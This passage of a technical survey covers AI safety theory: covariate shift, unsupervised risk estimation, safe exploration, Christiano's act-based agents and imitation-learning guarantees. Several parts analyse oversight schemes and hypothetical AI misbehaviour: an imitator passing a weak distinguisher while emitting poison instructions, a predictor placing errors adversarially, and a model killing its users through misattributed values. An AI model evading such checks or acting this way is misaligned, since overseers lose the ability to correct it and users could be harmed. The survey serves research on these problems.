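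In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved learning guarantees for importance weighting with weights of any size, provided that the mean squared weight is finite. They also pointed out simple cases in which the method can fail. The mean squared weight is finite for a shift of *m* = 3, so the theorem applies, but a guarantee based on one effective example is of little use. The engineers also have to estimate the weights, because they don't know *p*₀ and *p*\*. Researchers are still working out how this affects the guarantees. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) includes a bound for estimated weights when the two distributions are Gaussians that differ only in their means.

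### Assumptions that nobody can test

Engineers don't need importance weights if the model family contains the true rule. This is the realizability assumption again, which Amodei and colleagues called having a well-specified model. One rule is then best under both distributions, and the only remaining danger is that there are too few data to identify it. Amodei and colleagues cited the KWIK framework here, which the other group had also drawn on. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a precise version of this result for kernel methods, a flexible family that Amodei and colleagues had suggested. When the mean squared weight is finite, a learner that ignores the weights still converges on the right function, although more slowly than a weighted one can.

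Amodei and colleagues doubted that well-specified models were available in practice. A richer family of models helps only up to a point. Even if the family contains every computer program, a finite amount of data lets a learner choose only among programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes nature may be longer.

Amodei and colleagues also objected that the covariate shift assumption is untestable, which they thought particularly bad for safety because the system would fail silently. Suppose the robot learned in a factory to throw away oily rags, and then moves to a repair shop where the mechanics want to keep theirs. The rags look the same, so unlabelled pictures from the shop can't show that the right answer has changed, and importance weighting would give a low estimate of the error rate.

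One alternative is to assume that something else stays fixed. During an epidemic, for example, the share of patients with influenza changes, but the symptoms influenza causes may not. In that case, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x*|*y*) stays the same. Assumptions like this are usually easier to check against unlabelled data, but models that use them have to describe how the inputs arise as well as how to label them, and they tend to do worse when that description is wrong.

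### Partially specified models

Amodei and colleagues were more interested in methods that make only a few assumptions about the data. Their example was a linear regression, *y* = ⟨*w*\*, *x*⟩ + *v*, in which the noise *v* averages zero at every *x*. Suppose the time the robot needs for a room is a fixed number of minutes per square metre, plus a fixed number per desk, plus noise. The engineers do not have to know how the noise is distributed, or whether it is larger in big rooms. With enough data they can still find both numbers. Because these numbers give the best prediction (in squared error) for each room, they remain the best when the robot moves to a building with a different mix of rooms.

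The part of the model that the engineers specify must still be true. If each square metre takes longer in very large rooms, numbers that fit small offices will be wrong for a warehouse. Economists had developed many tools for partially specified models, including the generalized method of moments, which estimates quantities from averages without a full description of the data. Machine-learning researchers had used these tools much less. Amodei and colleagues left open whether partially specified models could scale to complex modern applications or would be limited to simple situations and cautious predictions.

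### Estimating errors without labels

Unsupervised risk estimation uses only a partial model of a system's errors to estimate how often a trained model is wrong on unlabelled inputs from *p*\*. It can work even when these inputs look nothing like the training inputs. The trained model may be unable to predict them well, but the engineer only needs to find that its error rate is high.

Errors can be measured without knowing the right answers by comparing independent predictions. For example, the robot might use a camera, a microphone and a chemical sensor to make three separate predictions of whether a spill is water or oil. If each sensor is equally reliable for water and oil, and their errors are independent given the kind of spill, then two sensors that are right with probabilities *a* and *b* agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With *c* = 2*a* − 1 and *d* = 2*b* − 1, this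 equals (1 + *cd*)/2, so the product *cd* can be calculated from the agreement rate.

Suppose the camera and microphone agree on 74 percent of spills, the camera and chemical sensor on 66 percent, and the microphone and chemical sensor on 62 percent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the camera and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.64, the square of the camera's value. That value is 0.8, so the camera is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the microphone and 70 percent for the chemical sensor. With only two sensors, there would be one product and two unknowns, so there would be no unique answer.

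In the same month as "Concrete Problems", Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, proved a much more general result. Their main assumptions are that the input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the true label, and that the model's loss is the sum of a contribution from each view. They could estimate the model's expected loss from unlabelled data as accurately as they liked. Their method works for several kinds of loss, including the log loss, which depends on the probabilities a model assigns and not just on its final guess. The number of examples required grows with the number of classes and as the rarest class becomes rarer, but it does not depend on how many parameters the model has, how it was trained, or how far *p*\* is from *p*₀.

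The agreement rates would be the same if the three sensors were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, because reversing every guess doesn't change how often the sensors agree. Steinhardt and Liang gave the example of a classifier that learns to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 before people swap the meanings of the two labels, a change that can't be detected from unlabelled data. Their method therefore reports the lowest loss that any relabelling of the classes would give, which is the true loss only if the model's labels at least roughly match the right ones.

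Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. To make sure the assumption held, they built each test image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 such images, then dimmed the edges of new images by increasing amounts. The method accurately estimated the model's loss from 10,000 unlabelled images at each level of dimming. When they used the estimates to retrain the model, it did worse than the original on slightly dimmed images but was much more robust on heavily dimmed ones, where it did about as well as a model trained on labelled examples of the same kind.

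The experiment confirms that the algorithm works when its assumption is true, but it doesn't measure how often real data have three independent views. Steinhardt and Liang called the independence assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. Even different ways of writing a 4 can make the views of a digit depend on one another, and Steinhardt and Liang extended the theorem to cover some such cases. For safety, the worrying case is a shared cause of failure. If steam in the room affects all three of the robot's sensors in the same way, they will agree on every spill, and the calculated error rate for each will be zero even when they are wrong.

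### Contracts for learning systems

Some of the group found it helpful to view these methods as giving machine learning a contract. In ordinary software, a component's documentation states what it will do for which inputs, so programmers can rely on it. For example, a routine that sorts any list of numbers works as well in a new program as in the old one. A trained model has only an implicit contract that it should perform well if the training and test distributions are identical. Amodei and colleagues considered this contract extremely brittle because the condition is difficult to check and rarely true.

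Concrete Problems in AI Safety called for weaker conditions that were easier to reason about. Steinhardt and Liang presented their theorem as a contract of this kind: if the three-view assumption holds, the estimated test error is close to the true error. They called conformal prediction, whose fixed error rate MIRI found too high, another interesting contract.

A system that recognizes an unfamiliar situation must still decide how to respond. Amodei and colleagues thought the natural response was to ask a human, but noted that it is often unclear what to ask when the output is complicated, and that there may be no time to ask. An agent that can act could also move closer to a speaker it cannot hear, or try a risky chemical reaction under controlled conditions. They described this problem as mostly unexplored. It leads directly to safe exploration, because gathering information can itself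 be dangerous.

### Six routes to safe exploration

Reinforcement learning requires exploration, which means taking actions that do not look best at the moment but may teach the agent something. Common methods choose some actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, without accounting for danger. An agent that explores this way in a video game loses a few points, but a robot helicopter may crash and be damaged beyond repair.

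Engineers often prevented dangerous exploration by hard-coding safeguards. They might program a helicopter to gain altitude whenever it came too close to the ground, regardless of what it had learned. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but doubted that anyone could list every possible failure of a system that runs a power grid. They thought a little general knowledge should often be enough to predict which actions are dangerous, just as someone who wants to learn about tigers can work out that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

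They counted safe exploration as perhaps the most studied of their five problems, and described six general routes that researchers had taken. Three of these rely mainly on engineering, and Amodei and colleagues attached no guarantee to them:

- Demonstrations reduce the need to explore. An expert shows the agent nearly optimal behaviour, and any further learning stays close to it.
- Simulation moves the accidents into a computer. The agent learns there what is dangerous and then explores more cautiously in the real world, which no simulator can copy perfectly.
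- Human oversight means checking risky actions with a person. The agent may explore too much or too fast for this, so it has to judge well which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

The other three routes had produced theorems, each with its own assumptions. One route changes what the agent optimizes. Suppose one way of mopping always earns 10 points, while another earns 12 but loses 1,000 once in a thousand attempts. The second averages about 11 points, so an ordinary agent will choose it. A risk-sensitive agent might instead maximize its worst result, penalize variation, or keep the chance of a very bad result below some limit. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, reviewed two guarantees of this type. In one, an adversary chooses the environment's behaviour from a known set of possibilities, but this method seemed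 impossible to combine with a separate goal of exploring. The other is accurate only when the agent's uncertainty about the environment is small. Amodei and colleagues added that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive methods they surveyed with deep neural networks.

Another approach to safe exploration is oversight by a trusted policy. If engineers have a control program they trust and a model of the environment, they can let the agent do anything from which the trusted program could recover. A helicopter may dive as long as the trusted program could still pull it out. Control engineers can prove that recovery is possible by using reachability analysis, which works out the states from which a controller can still reach safety. Moldovan and Abbeel described versions for linear systems in which outside disturbances stay within known limits.

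The remaining approach is bounded exploration, in which the agent moves freely within a region where it can undo or survive any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel proved the main theorem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites for this idea.

### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel pointed out that most guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption because they can break.

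They therefore defined safety as the ability to return. The agent starts at home, and someone may recall it at an unpredictable moment. Its exploration plan is safe at level δ if it can then get home with probability at least δ. The agent does not know exactly how its environment works, so this probability is averaged over possible environments, weighted by the agent's Bayesian beliefs.

Simpler definitions of safety fail. Banning dangerous states is not enough, because the same action in the same state can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. Requiring that a way home exist in every environment the agent considers possible is not enough either. If the way home is to the left in half of them and straight ahead in the other half, and the wrong choice is fatal, the agent is in danger even though it knows that a route exists.

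Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They then found a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It replaces the mixture of environments with a single average one, and subtracts a penalty from the estimated chance of return wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. They also proved that the result never exceeds the true chance of return under the agent's beliefs. Any plan that meets the condition is therefore safe, but the condition also rejects some safe plans. In one example, the agent had a one in five chance of finding its way back blocked, and the method estimated it at two in five.

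The method was tested in a simulation of a Mars rover, based on satellite measurements of a 2-by-1-kilometre area. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could easily get stuck in a crater, and with an ordinary exploration method it soon did. With the safe method set to a safety level of 98 percent, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did with the ordinary one, by a standard measure of information. At 70 percent it learned about eleven times as much. Caution improved exploration here because a stranded rover learns nothing more. No plan could meet a safety level of 100 percent.

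The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. In the rover's model for the Mars test, heights in different places varied independently around the satellite measurements, with errors of a known size. If the true probabilities make up only a fraction 1/*k* of the agent's mixture, as in Taylor's grain-of-truth assumption, an estimated 2 percent chance of being stranded could really be as high as 2*k* percent. For *k* = 10 that is 20 percent, and for *k* = 50 it is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

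Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, obtained similar guarantees with less computation. Their agent starts with a set of states known to be safe and extends it step by step, using a statistical model of how safety varies between states. The theorem covers only environments that have a finite number of states and where each action has one fixed result, and an office robot's environment meets neither condition.

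### Proposed experiments and statistical assurances

Amodei and colleagues ended their discussion of each problem by suggesting experiments. For distributional shift, they proposed training a leading speech recognizer on a standard set of recordings and making it well calibrated on others, including noisy and accented speech. For example, a well-calibrated recognizer correctly transcribes about 70 percent of the words to which it assigns 70 percent confidence. It could transcribe accented speech poorly as long as its confidence fell with its accuracy, but it would have to keep its performance on the original recordings. They also proposed an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond sensibly to its own estimate of its transcription errors.

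For safe exploration, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a suite of toy environments with hidden dangers. Mars simulations and helicopter competitions already offered something similar, but an agent might learn to avoid only the dangers particular to one environment. The suite would therefore contain conceptually different pitfalls, both physical and abstract, that followed enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict and avoid them. The eventual goal was a single design that could learn to avoid catastrophe in every environment. The agents would suffer simulated catastrophes while learning, which is acceptable in a test but would rule out the same procedure on a real power grid. In January 2017, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017) presented demonstrations of distributional shift and safe exploration problems in a collection of software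 environments for training agents. Other researchers later built benchmarks like those proposed in *Concrete Problems*.

These proposals were empirical, but Amodei and colleagues hoped they would eventually lead to guarantees. They wrote that it seemed critical to detect failures under distributional shift and ultimately to have "statistical assurances about how often they'll happen". They wanted models that could consistently estimate or bound their performance on new distributions. Amodei told Baum that he had become interested in finding "some theoretical basis for guaranteeing that something bad won't happen". The group admired the formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that such proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning.

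Amodei and colleagues sought assurance about a system's error rate, whereas MIRI wanted no errors. Tests on examples from *p*₀ cannot establish the error rate on *p*\*, just as the valve controller's 1 percent figure did not cover pressures absent from its training data. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing whether a single method could estimate its own error rate on new data across many unrelated tasks, such as speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision. They thought success would inspire confidence in how the method handled novel inputs, though trusting it on a new task would still require generalizing from those already tried.

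## Christiano's online guarantees, act-based agents and imitation

Christiano assumed a capable learner and asked what people could safely build from it. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, he wanted claims of the form "if we had an AI that could do X well, we could build one that does Y well". X might be predicting what a person will do next, and Y running that person's office. Researchers can prove such a claim before anyone knows how to build the AI that does X, and the proof will still hold if the eventual design is nothing like the machine learning of 2016.

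This depends on what "well" means. Christiano preferred to define it with a regret bound, or online guarantee, which permits errors but still applies when the cases result from the system's own behaviour. No real system would meet a standard of perfection, and a batch guarantee is unsuitable because a system that acts changes what it sees next.

### Small and large regret

Christiano called regret small if it grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, and large if it grows in proportion to that size. A class rich enough to describe people would be far larger than the valve's 1,024 rules. If each hypothesis is a program 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them. Small regret is then on the order of 100, while a learner with large regret could keep making errors for longer than the universe has existed.

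As with the valve and the lock, the kind depends on whether the learner can evaluate options it did not try. An assistant that answers its user's letters could be in either position. If the user writes a reply, the assistant can score every hypothesis about what the user would write, including those it had ignored. If the assistant sends its own draft, it learns only about that draft. Another draft might have been better, or might have ended a friendship, but the assistant can't find out without sending it.

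One argument for copying people comes from learning theory. Predicting a person's action has small regret, whereas searching for the action with the best consequences usually has large regret. It also helps if an overseer can judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out, because the learner then gets information about actions it never took.

### The predictor that saves up points

A predictor can have a low total error and still get important questions wrong. Christiano imagined one that makes up for those mistakes by earning "points" for being unusually good at trivial details.

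Suppose the best predictor in the comparison class gets every important question right but can only guess at 1,000 yes-or-no details, such as whether the last digit of a thermometer reading is odd. It loses one bit on each detail, or 1,000 bits in total. A more capable predictor gets every detail right but gives the true answers to 100 important questions a probability of only 1/1,024 each, losing ten bits each time. Its total loss is also 1,000 bits, so its regret is zero even though it was badly wrong about 100 important questions.

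Christiano fixed this by comparing the predictor with a class of simple modifications of itself. One modified version keeps the predictor's answers on the details and uses the rival's answers on the important questions. It loses no bits on either kind of question, so the predictor's regret against it is the full 1,000 bits. If the guarantee limits this regret to 20 bits, the predictor can give at most two of those 100 wrong answers. The points the predictor earned on the details no longer offset its errors, because the modified version earned them too.

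The repair works only if a simple rule can identify the important questions. It is also harder to achieve than a bound against a fixed list, because changing the predictor also changes the modified versions. The predictor may still use up its 20 bits on the two questions that matter most, which is why Christiano treated catastrophes as a separate problem.

### Act-based agents

The systems that Christiano hoped to build from good predictors were act-based agents. He had three kinds in mind:

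- An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of.
- An imitator takes the action its user would take, or would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer, going by the user's short-term preferences.

Preferences can be more or less "narrow". A chess player may want, from narrowest to broadest, to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to impress colleagues and to live a fulfilling life. An act-based agent works near the narrow end. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly where the important line between narrow and broad fell, or at what scale errors became dangerous.

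He claimed that such agents tolerate errors in their model of the user. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that a user would not approve of being killed, would not choose it, and does not want it as a means to anything. An agent with a slightly wrong model will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user can then correct the model. Christiano pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a large crater of good-enough behaviours that all eventually lead to the same place, so designers only have to achieve one of them.

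The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thought users could keep up if they had help from other act-based agents and could delegate decisions to people they trusted. It would be fine, for example, if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. But approval is a good guide only if the overseer can tell what the system has done. MIRI made this problem a research topic called informed oversight.

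Yudkowsky objected to the claim about robustness. As Christiano reported it, a system that predicts humans might generalize that they take and approve the actions that maximize expected utility, under a learned notion of utility that differs from the real one. It might then kill its users, or do something else irreversible, because that action scores highest under the values it has wrongly attributed to them.

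Christiano replied that this would be a bad prediction of what the human would do. To a person it looks comically bad, so the question is how hard it is for a machine to detect that the prediction is wrong or at least uncertain. He conceded that the error may be obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans. Ryan Carey, who later worked with him on catastrophes, commented that the reply seems right for a system that samples from the things people do, but that a system that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval may still find a strange, extreme action that its model wrongly rates highly.

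An online guarantee does not settle this dispute. A hypothesis about the user loses weight only when it predicts badly, and Yudkowsky's utility-maximizing model might predict ordinary behaviour well for years before making a serious error, and that first error could be fatal. For Christiano's reply to work, the system must also give weight to a better model of the user and detect that the two models' predictions differ before it acts.

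### The copycat and the blocks

Imitation seems to avoid the danger of searching for extremes. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that it was already a dominant way of training systems, though few researchers described it that way. Object recognition systems copy people who label pictures, and translation systems copy translators. He thought imitation might stop working and be replaced by other methods as systems grew more capable, but he did not expect it to become dangerous.

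His essay *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. One can imagine the user operating the machine by remote control. The user may be bad at this, but the copycat can imitate a human who has help from another AI. It can also use a planning algorithm to predict what plan the human would choose, so it isn't limited to methods that people normally think of as prediction.

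The copycat is attractive for safety because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. This argument assumes that the machine can copy its user exactly, and most realistic machines can't.

Christiano's example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. In 95 percent of trials the human succeeds, in about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses. The robot can succeed only by taking ten seconds, but it can fail almost exactly as the human does. The best imitation, by several natural measures, is then to fail every time:

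- A robot that always fails does the same thing as the human in 5 percent of trials. One that always stacks slowly never does.
- A judge who sees one attempt by each has to guess only when both piles collapse. The judge is therefore right 97.5 percent of the time about a robot that always fails, and 100 percent of the time about one that stacks slowly.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is 4.3 bits for the robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the human never does.

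People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does. So the guarantee for imitation is unavailable for this robot, and nobody would want it anyway. In learning theory terms, realizability fails because the robot cannot reproduce the human's behaviour. Christiano thought it sensible to fall back on maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. Maximization brings back some of the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid, so he also looked for a way to fix imitation.

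### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a fix in which the human makes the task easier to copy. The fix is meant for machines with uneven abilities, which may be able to manipulate a user but not imitate one. It adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one system produces imitations and another tries to detect them. The three players are Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI in training; and Eva, another AI that tries to tell Hugh and Arthur apart.

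1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at both results and guesses who produced which.
3. Arthur adjusts his behaviour so that Eva will take him for Hugh.
4. Hugh adjusts his so that Eva will take him for Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

In the blocks example, Eva soon learns that a collapsed pile must be Arthur's, because Hugh never fails, and that a pile finished in three seconds must be Hugh's. For Eva to be unable to tell them apart, Arthur has to stop failing and Hugh has to slow down. Once both succeed in ten seconds, Eva can only guess which of them built the pile.

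Christiano described the result as the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which can be much weaker than either player. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection can't move at all. More precisely, training fails when Eva can learn to divide the methods of doing the task into two sets, where Hugh can't learn to succeed with any method in the first and Arthur can't learn to succeed with any method in the second.

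Arthur optimizes only for winning the guessing game, not for what happens in the world, and every choice about how to achieve the result comes from Hugh. Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Hugh is very unlikely to cause a disaster, so if Eva can recognize one, she can treat it as evidence that Arthur acted, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid causing one.

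After training, most of Arthur's actions would go ahead unchecked. Occasionally, at random or because another system flags a possible error, the process pauses before the action takes effect. Hugh works out what he would do without seeing Arthur's choice, and Eva guesses which action is whose. Arthur loses a point if she is right and gains one if she is wrong. He chooses every action as though it will be checked.

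*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the scheme with a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which also trains a classifier to separate an expert from an imitator. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. The classifier may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. If the AI then concentrates on trying to collect stars, it may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. In Christiano's version, the human examines the classifier, sees that collecting stars distinguishes him from the AI, and stops doing it.

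If Eva trains only against Arthur's latest strategy, the two may keep cycling through the same strategies. To avoid this, Christiano suggested training her against all of Arthur's strategies so far, with some reward for unpredictability. This is a form of multiplicative weights, the family of algorithms that includes weighted majority, and it has strong guarantees in such games.

Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to fool her, and he may need AI assistance to behave like a machine. Systems limited to the intersection would have to help train their successors before the scheme could use all of Arthur's abilities. Christiano was less sure of this step than of the corresponding one for approval-directed agents. He argued, contrary to a common view, that imitation can exceed human ability because the human demonstrator can use AI too, but he called how far it can do so a big open question.

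### The guarantee that MIRI wanted from an imitator

MIRI arrived at imitation through its work on ambiguity identification. If a system should consult a human when its data are unclear, consulting a human could become its whole objective. Taylor and colleagues considered training a system to do what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. They wanted a measurable score that would rise as the imitation improved and would not reward harmful shortcuts, such as operating on the human's brain to find out what the human would have done.

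Taylor and colleagues posed the problem with a question-answering system A, which has a large collection of questions that one person has already answered. New questions then arrive one at a time, and A has to answer them as that person would. They asked how to train A with a statistical guarantee that it will eventually give good answers robustly. As far as they knew, nobody had studied which human-imitation tasks allow such a guarantee.

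They considered training A against a distinguisher B, as Christiano did with Eva, but saw that this could fail if B was not capable enough. If B can judge grammar but not content, A will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong.

Suppose A succeeds against B in the sense that no test B can carry out gives a positive result more than one percentage point more often for A than for the human. If B can recognize instructions for making poison, then A gives them at most one percentage point more often than the human does. Even if the human never gives any, A could still do so in about 100 of 10,000 answers. If B cannot recognize them, success against B places no limit on how often A gives them. An imitator much more capable than its distinguisher can therefore pass every test and still be dangerous. Christiano noted that experiments with adversarial networks had already shown the need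 to keep the imitator and distinguisher roughly equal.

Taylor and colleagues also considered variational autoencoders, which learn to produce data from hidden variables and to infer those variables from finished examples. These can efficiently imitate a person only if the person's procedure is "reversible". For example, picking two large prime numbers and writing down their product is easy to copy, but a variational autoencoder would also have to learn to recover the primes from the product, which is computationally very hard.

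They thought an imitator doing difficult work, such as designing a new type of jet engine, might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering itself. Christiano agreed that this was the main problem with imitation, though he didn't expect it to get radically worse as AI improved.

### How copying errors compound

MIRI's question-answering set-up leaves out how a system's actions affect what it sees next, since the next question need not depend on the last answer. If an imitator trained on an expert's driving drifts towards the edge of the road, it soon faces a view that may never have appeared in its training data.

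Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much worse than the expert an imitator can do. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and the imitator disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Plain copying can then raise the total cost above the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. The imitator would make about *T*ε errors over an expert's run. One error can take it into an unfamiliar situation, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to *T*.

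For *T* = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000, which equals the loss from getting every step wrong. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for an imitator that is 99.9 percent accurate.

Actual losses can be smaller than the bound but still large. A driver who has an independent 0.001 chance of leaving the road at each step, and never gets back on, spends an average of about 368 of the 1,000 steps off it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) gives an exact formula for a milder example, in which each output depends on the previous one and a second error can cancel the first. For the same numbers, the formula gives 284 mistakes.

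Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. The expert states what the right action would have been in each situation that came up.
4. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains again and returns to step 2.

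The expert is now a trusted mentor whom the learner can ask for the right action. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε plus a constant, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a step or so, *u* is about 1 and the main term is *T*ε, which in the example is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

This ε is the best average error rate that any single policy in the class achieves on all the situations collected during training. It may be higher than the error rate on the expert's own route, since the learner will get into more unusual situations. If a wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound goes back to *T*²ε. DAgger also requires the learner to make its errors during training. This was not a problem when Ross and colleagues tested it on the video games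 Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., but it would be on a power grid.

The proof treats each round of training as one case in an online learning problem, and it works for any learner whose average regret goes to zero. It therefore has the form Christiano wanted, in which a good online learner can be used to build a system that imitates well over long tasks.

### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that whether plain copying is worse than copying with corrections depends on the assumptions. For more than a decade, many researchers had taken the *T*²ε result to mean that plain copying was inherently worse. The paper studies plain copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual actions. It assumes that the expert always acts the same way in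 a given situation and that the learner's class contains the expert's policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator then falls short of the expert by at most 8*R* ln(2*N*/δ)/*n*, where *R* is the largest possible total reward, *N* the number of policies in the class and *n* the number of complete demonstrations. This bound depends on the length of the task only through *R*, which may grow with it. For 1,024 policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 99 percent confidence, the shortfall is at most about 1 percent of *R*.

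The older bound is still correct, but it uses only the error rate per step. A wrong policy that errs at random on one step in 1,000 will disagree with the expert somewhere in 63 percent of 1,000-step demonstrations, so a few demonstrations will reveal it. A wrong policy that errs only in one run in 1,000, but on every step of that run, has the same error rate and is harder to catch. But it ruins only that one run, where every step is already wrong, so its errors can't compound further. Errors compound badly only when they are spread across many runs, and complete demonstrations tend to reveal such errors.

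Foster and colleagues also proved that a learner that can query the expert does no better in general than plain copying, even when mistakes are easy to correct. The result applies when one rule governs every step, as in most practical systems. If each step has its own rule, the size of the class grows with the length of the task, and DAgger can still help. They tested plain copying on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found no significant increase in the shortfall as the tasks became longer. The shortfall did increase in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attributed to the more complex policy needed for longer sequences.

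In these experiments the expert was a neural network, and the imitator had the same architecture, which ensured realizability. Human experts don't always act the same way, and Foster and colleagues proved that for such experts the shortfall can shrink as slowly as one over the square root of *n*. At that rate, getting within 1 percent of the expert's reward takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations, compared with on the order of 100 for a consistent expert. Both figures must be multiplied by the logarithm of the class size. Querying the expert doesn't avoid this slower rate in general.

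Realizability, the assumption that some policy in the class matches the expert, is the larger difficulty, as it was for Christiano's block-stacking robot. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when this assumption fails. Their results also cover next-token prediction, which trains language models to continue human text one piece at a time. They proved that, in the worst case, any next-token prediction objective multiplies the error of the best available policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Other methods could avoid this growth with the same kind of data, but there is a trade-off between limiting the error and limiting the amount of computation.

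Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) are consistent with this. The learner in these tasks sees only part of the situation, so it may be unable to reproduce what the expert does. Plain copying became much worse as the tasks got longer, while DAgger declined less. Plain copying had shown little such effect in similar tasks where the class contained the expert. The paper therefore suggests that a mismatched class is a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

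In robot control, a motor command is a number that the imitator never matches exactly, and small errors can grow. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error of a policy that looks only at the present state can grow as fast as 2^*H*, where *H* is the number of steps. If the robot commits to *k* actions at a time and can predict the whole group well, the growth is at most on the order of (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*). For 20 steps, the two formulas give about a million for single actions and about 1,300 for groups of five. Rounding the commands to a fixed set of values does not solve the problem. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding adds its own error, which also grows with the number of steps and which more demonstrations cannot remove. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in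 robots and other physical systems, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation. It recommends checking whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet before blaming imitation itself.

Corrections matter most when the demonstrations contain random errors that the learner should not copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings alone can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, whatever algorithm the learner uses. If 1 percent of the expert's actions are corrupted, only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps will be error-free. The paper's alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the expert gives feedback on the learner's own attempts, as in DAgger.

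## How much damage a hostile predictor can do before it is ruled out

A human expert has time to correct only a small share of what a busy system does. In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano posed an open theoretical problem about how to choose that share. In it, a system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a certain person would say, and the person has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if any prediction is unacceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

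Most of Christiano's other assumptions are generous. The questions come from the same distribution every day. Some "good enough" predictor exists, and any predictor whose expected log loss for the day is within one bit of that predictor's is also acceptable. Over any sequence of answers that it learns from, the system's own predictor has a total log loss at most 10 bits higher than the good-enough predictor's. But its errors may be adversarial, falling wherever they do the most harm.

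### What ten bits allow

A Bayesian mixture satisfies the 10-bit assumption if the true hypothesis starts with at least 1/1,024 of the weight. Call the true hypothesis *μ*, its starting weight *w*, and the mixture *ξ*. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of answers *x* is the weighted sum of the probabilities that its hypotheses give. That sum includes the term for *μ*, and no other term is negative, so

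*ξ*(*x*) ≥ *w* · *μ*(*x*).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−ln *ξ*(*x*) ≤ −ln *μ*(*x*) + ln(1/*w*).

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/*w*), no matter how many answers there are. For *w* = 1/1,024, this is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits.

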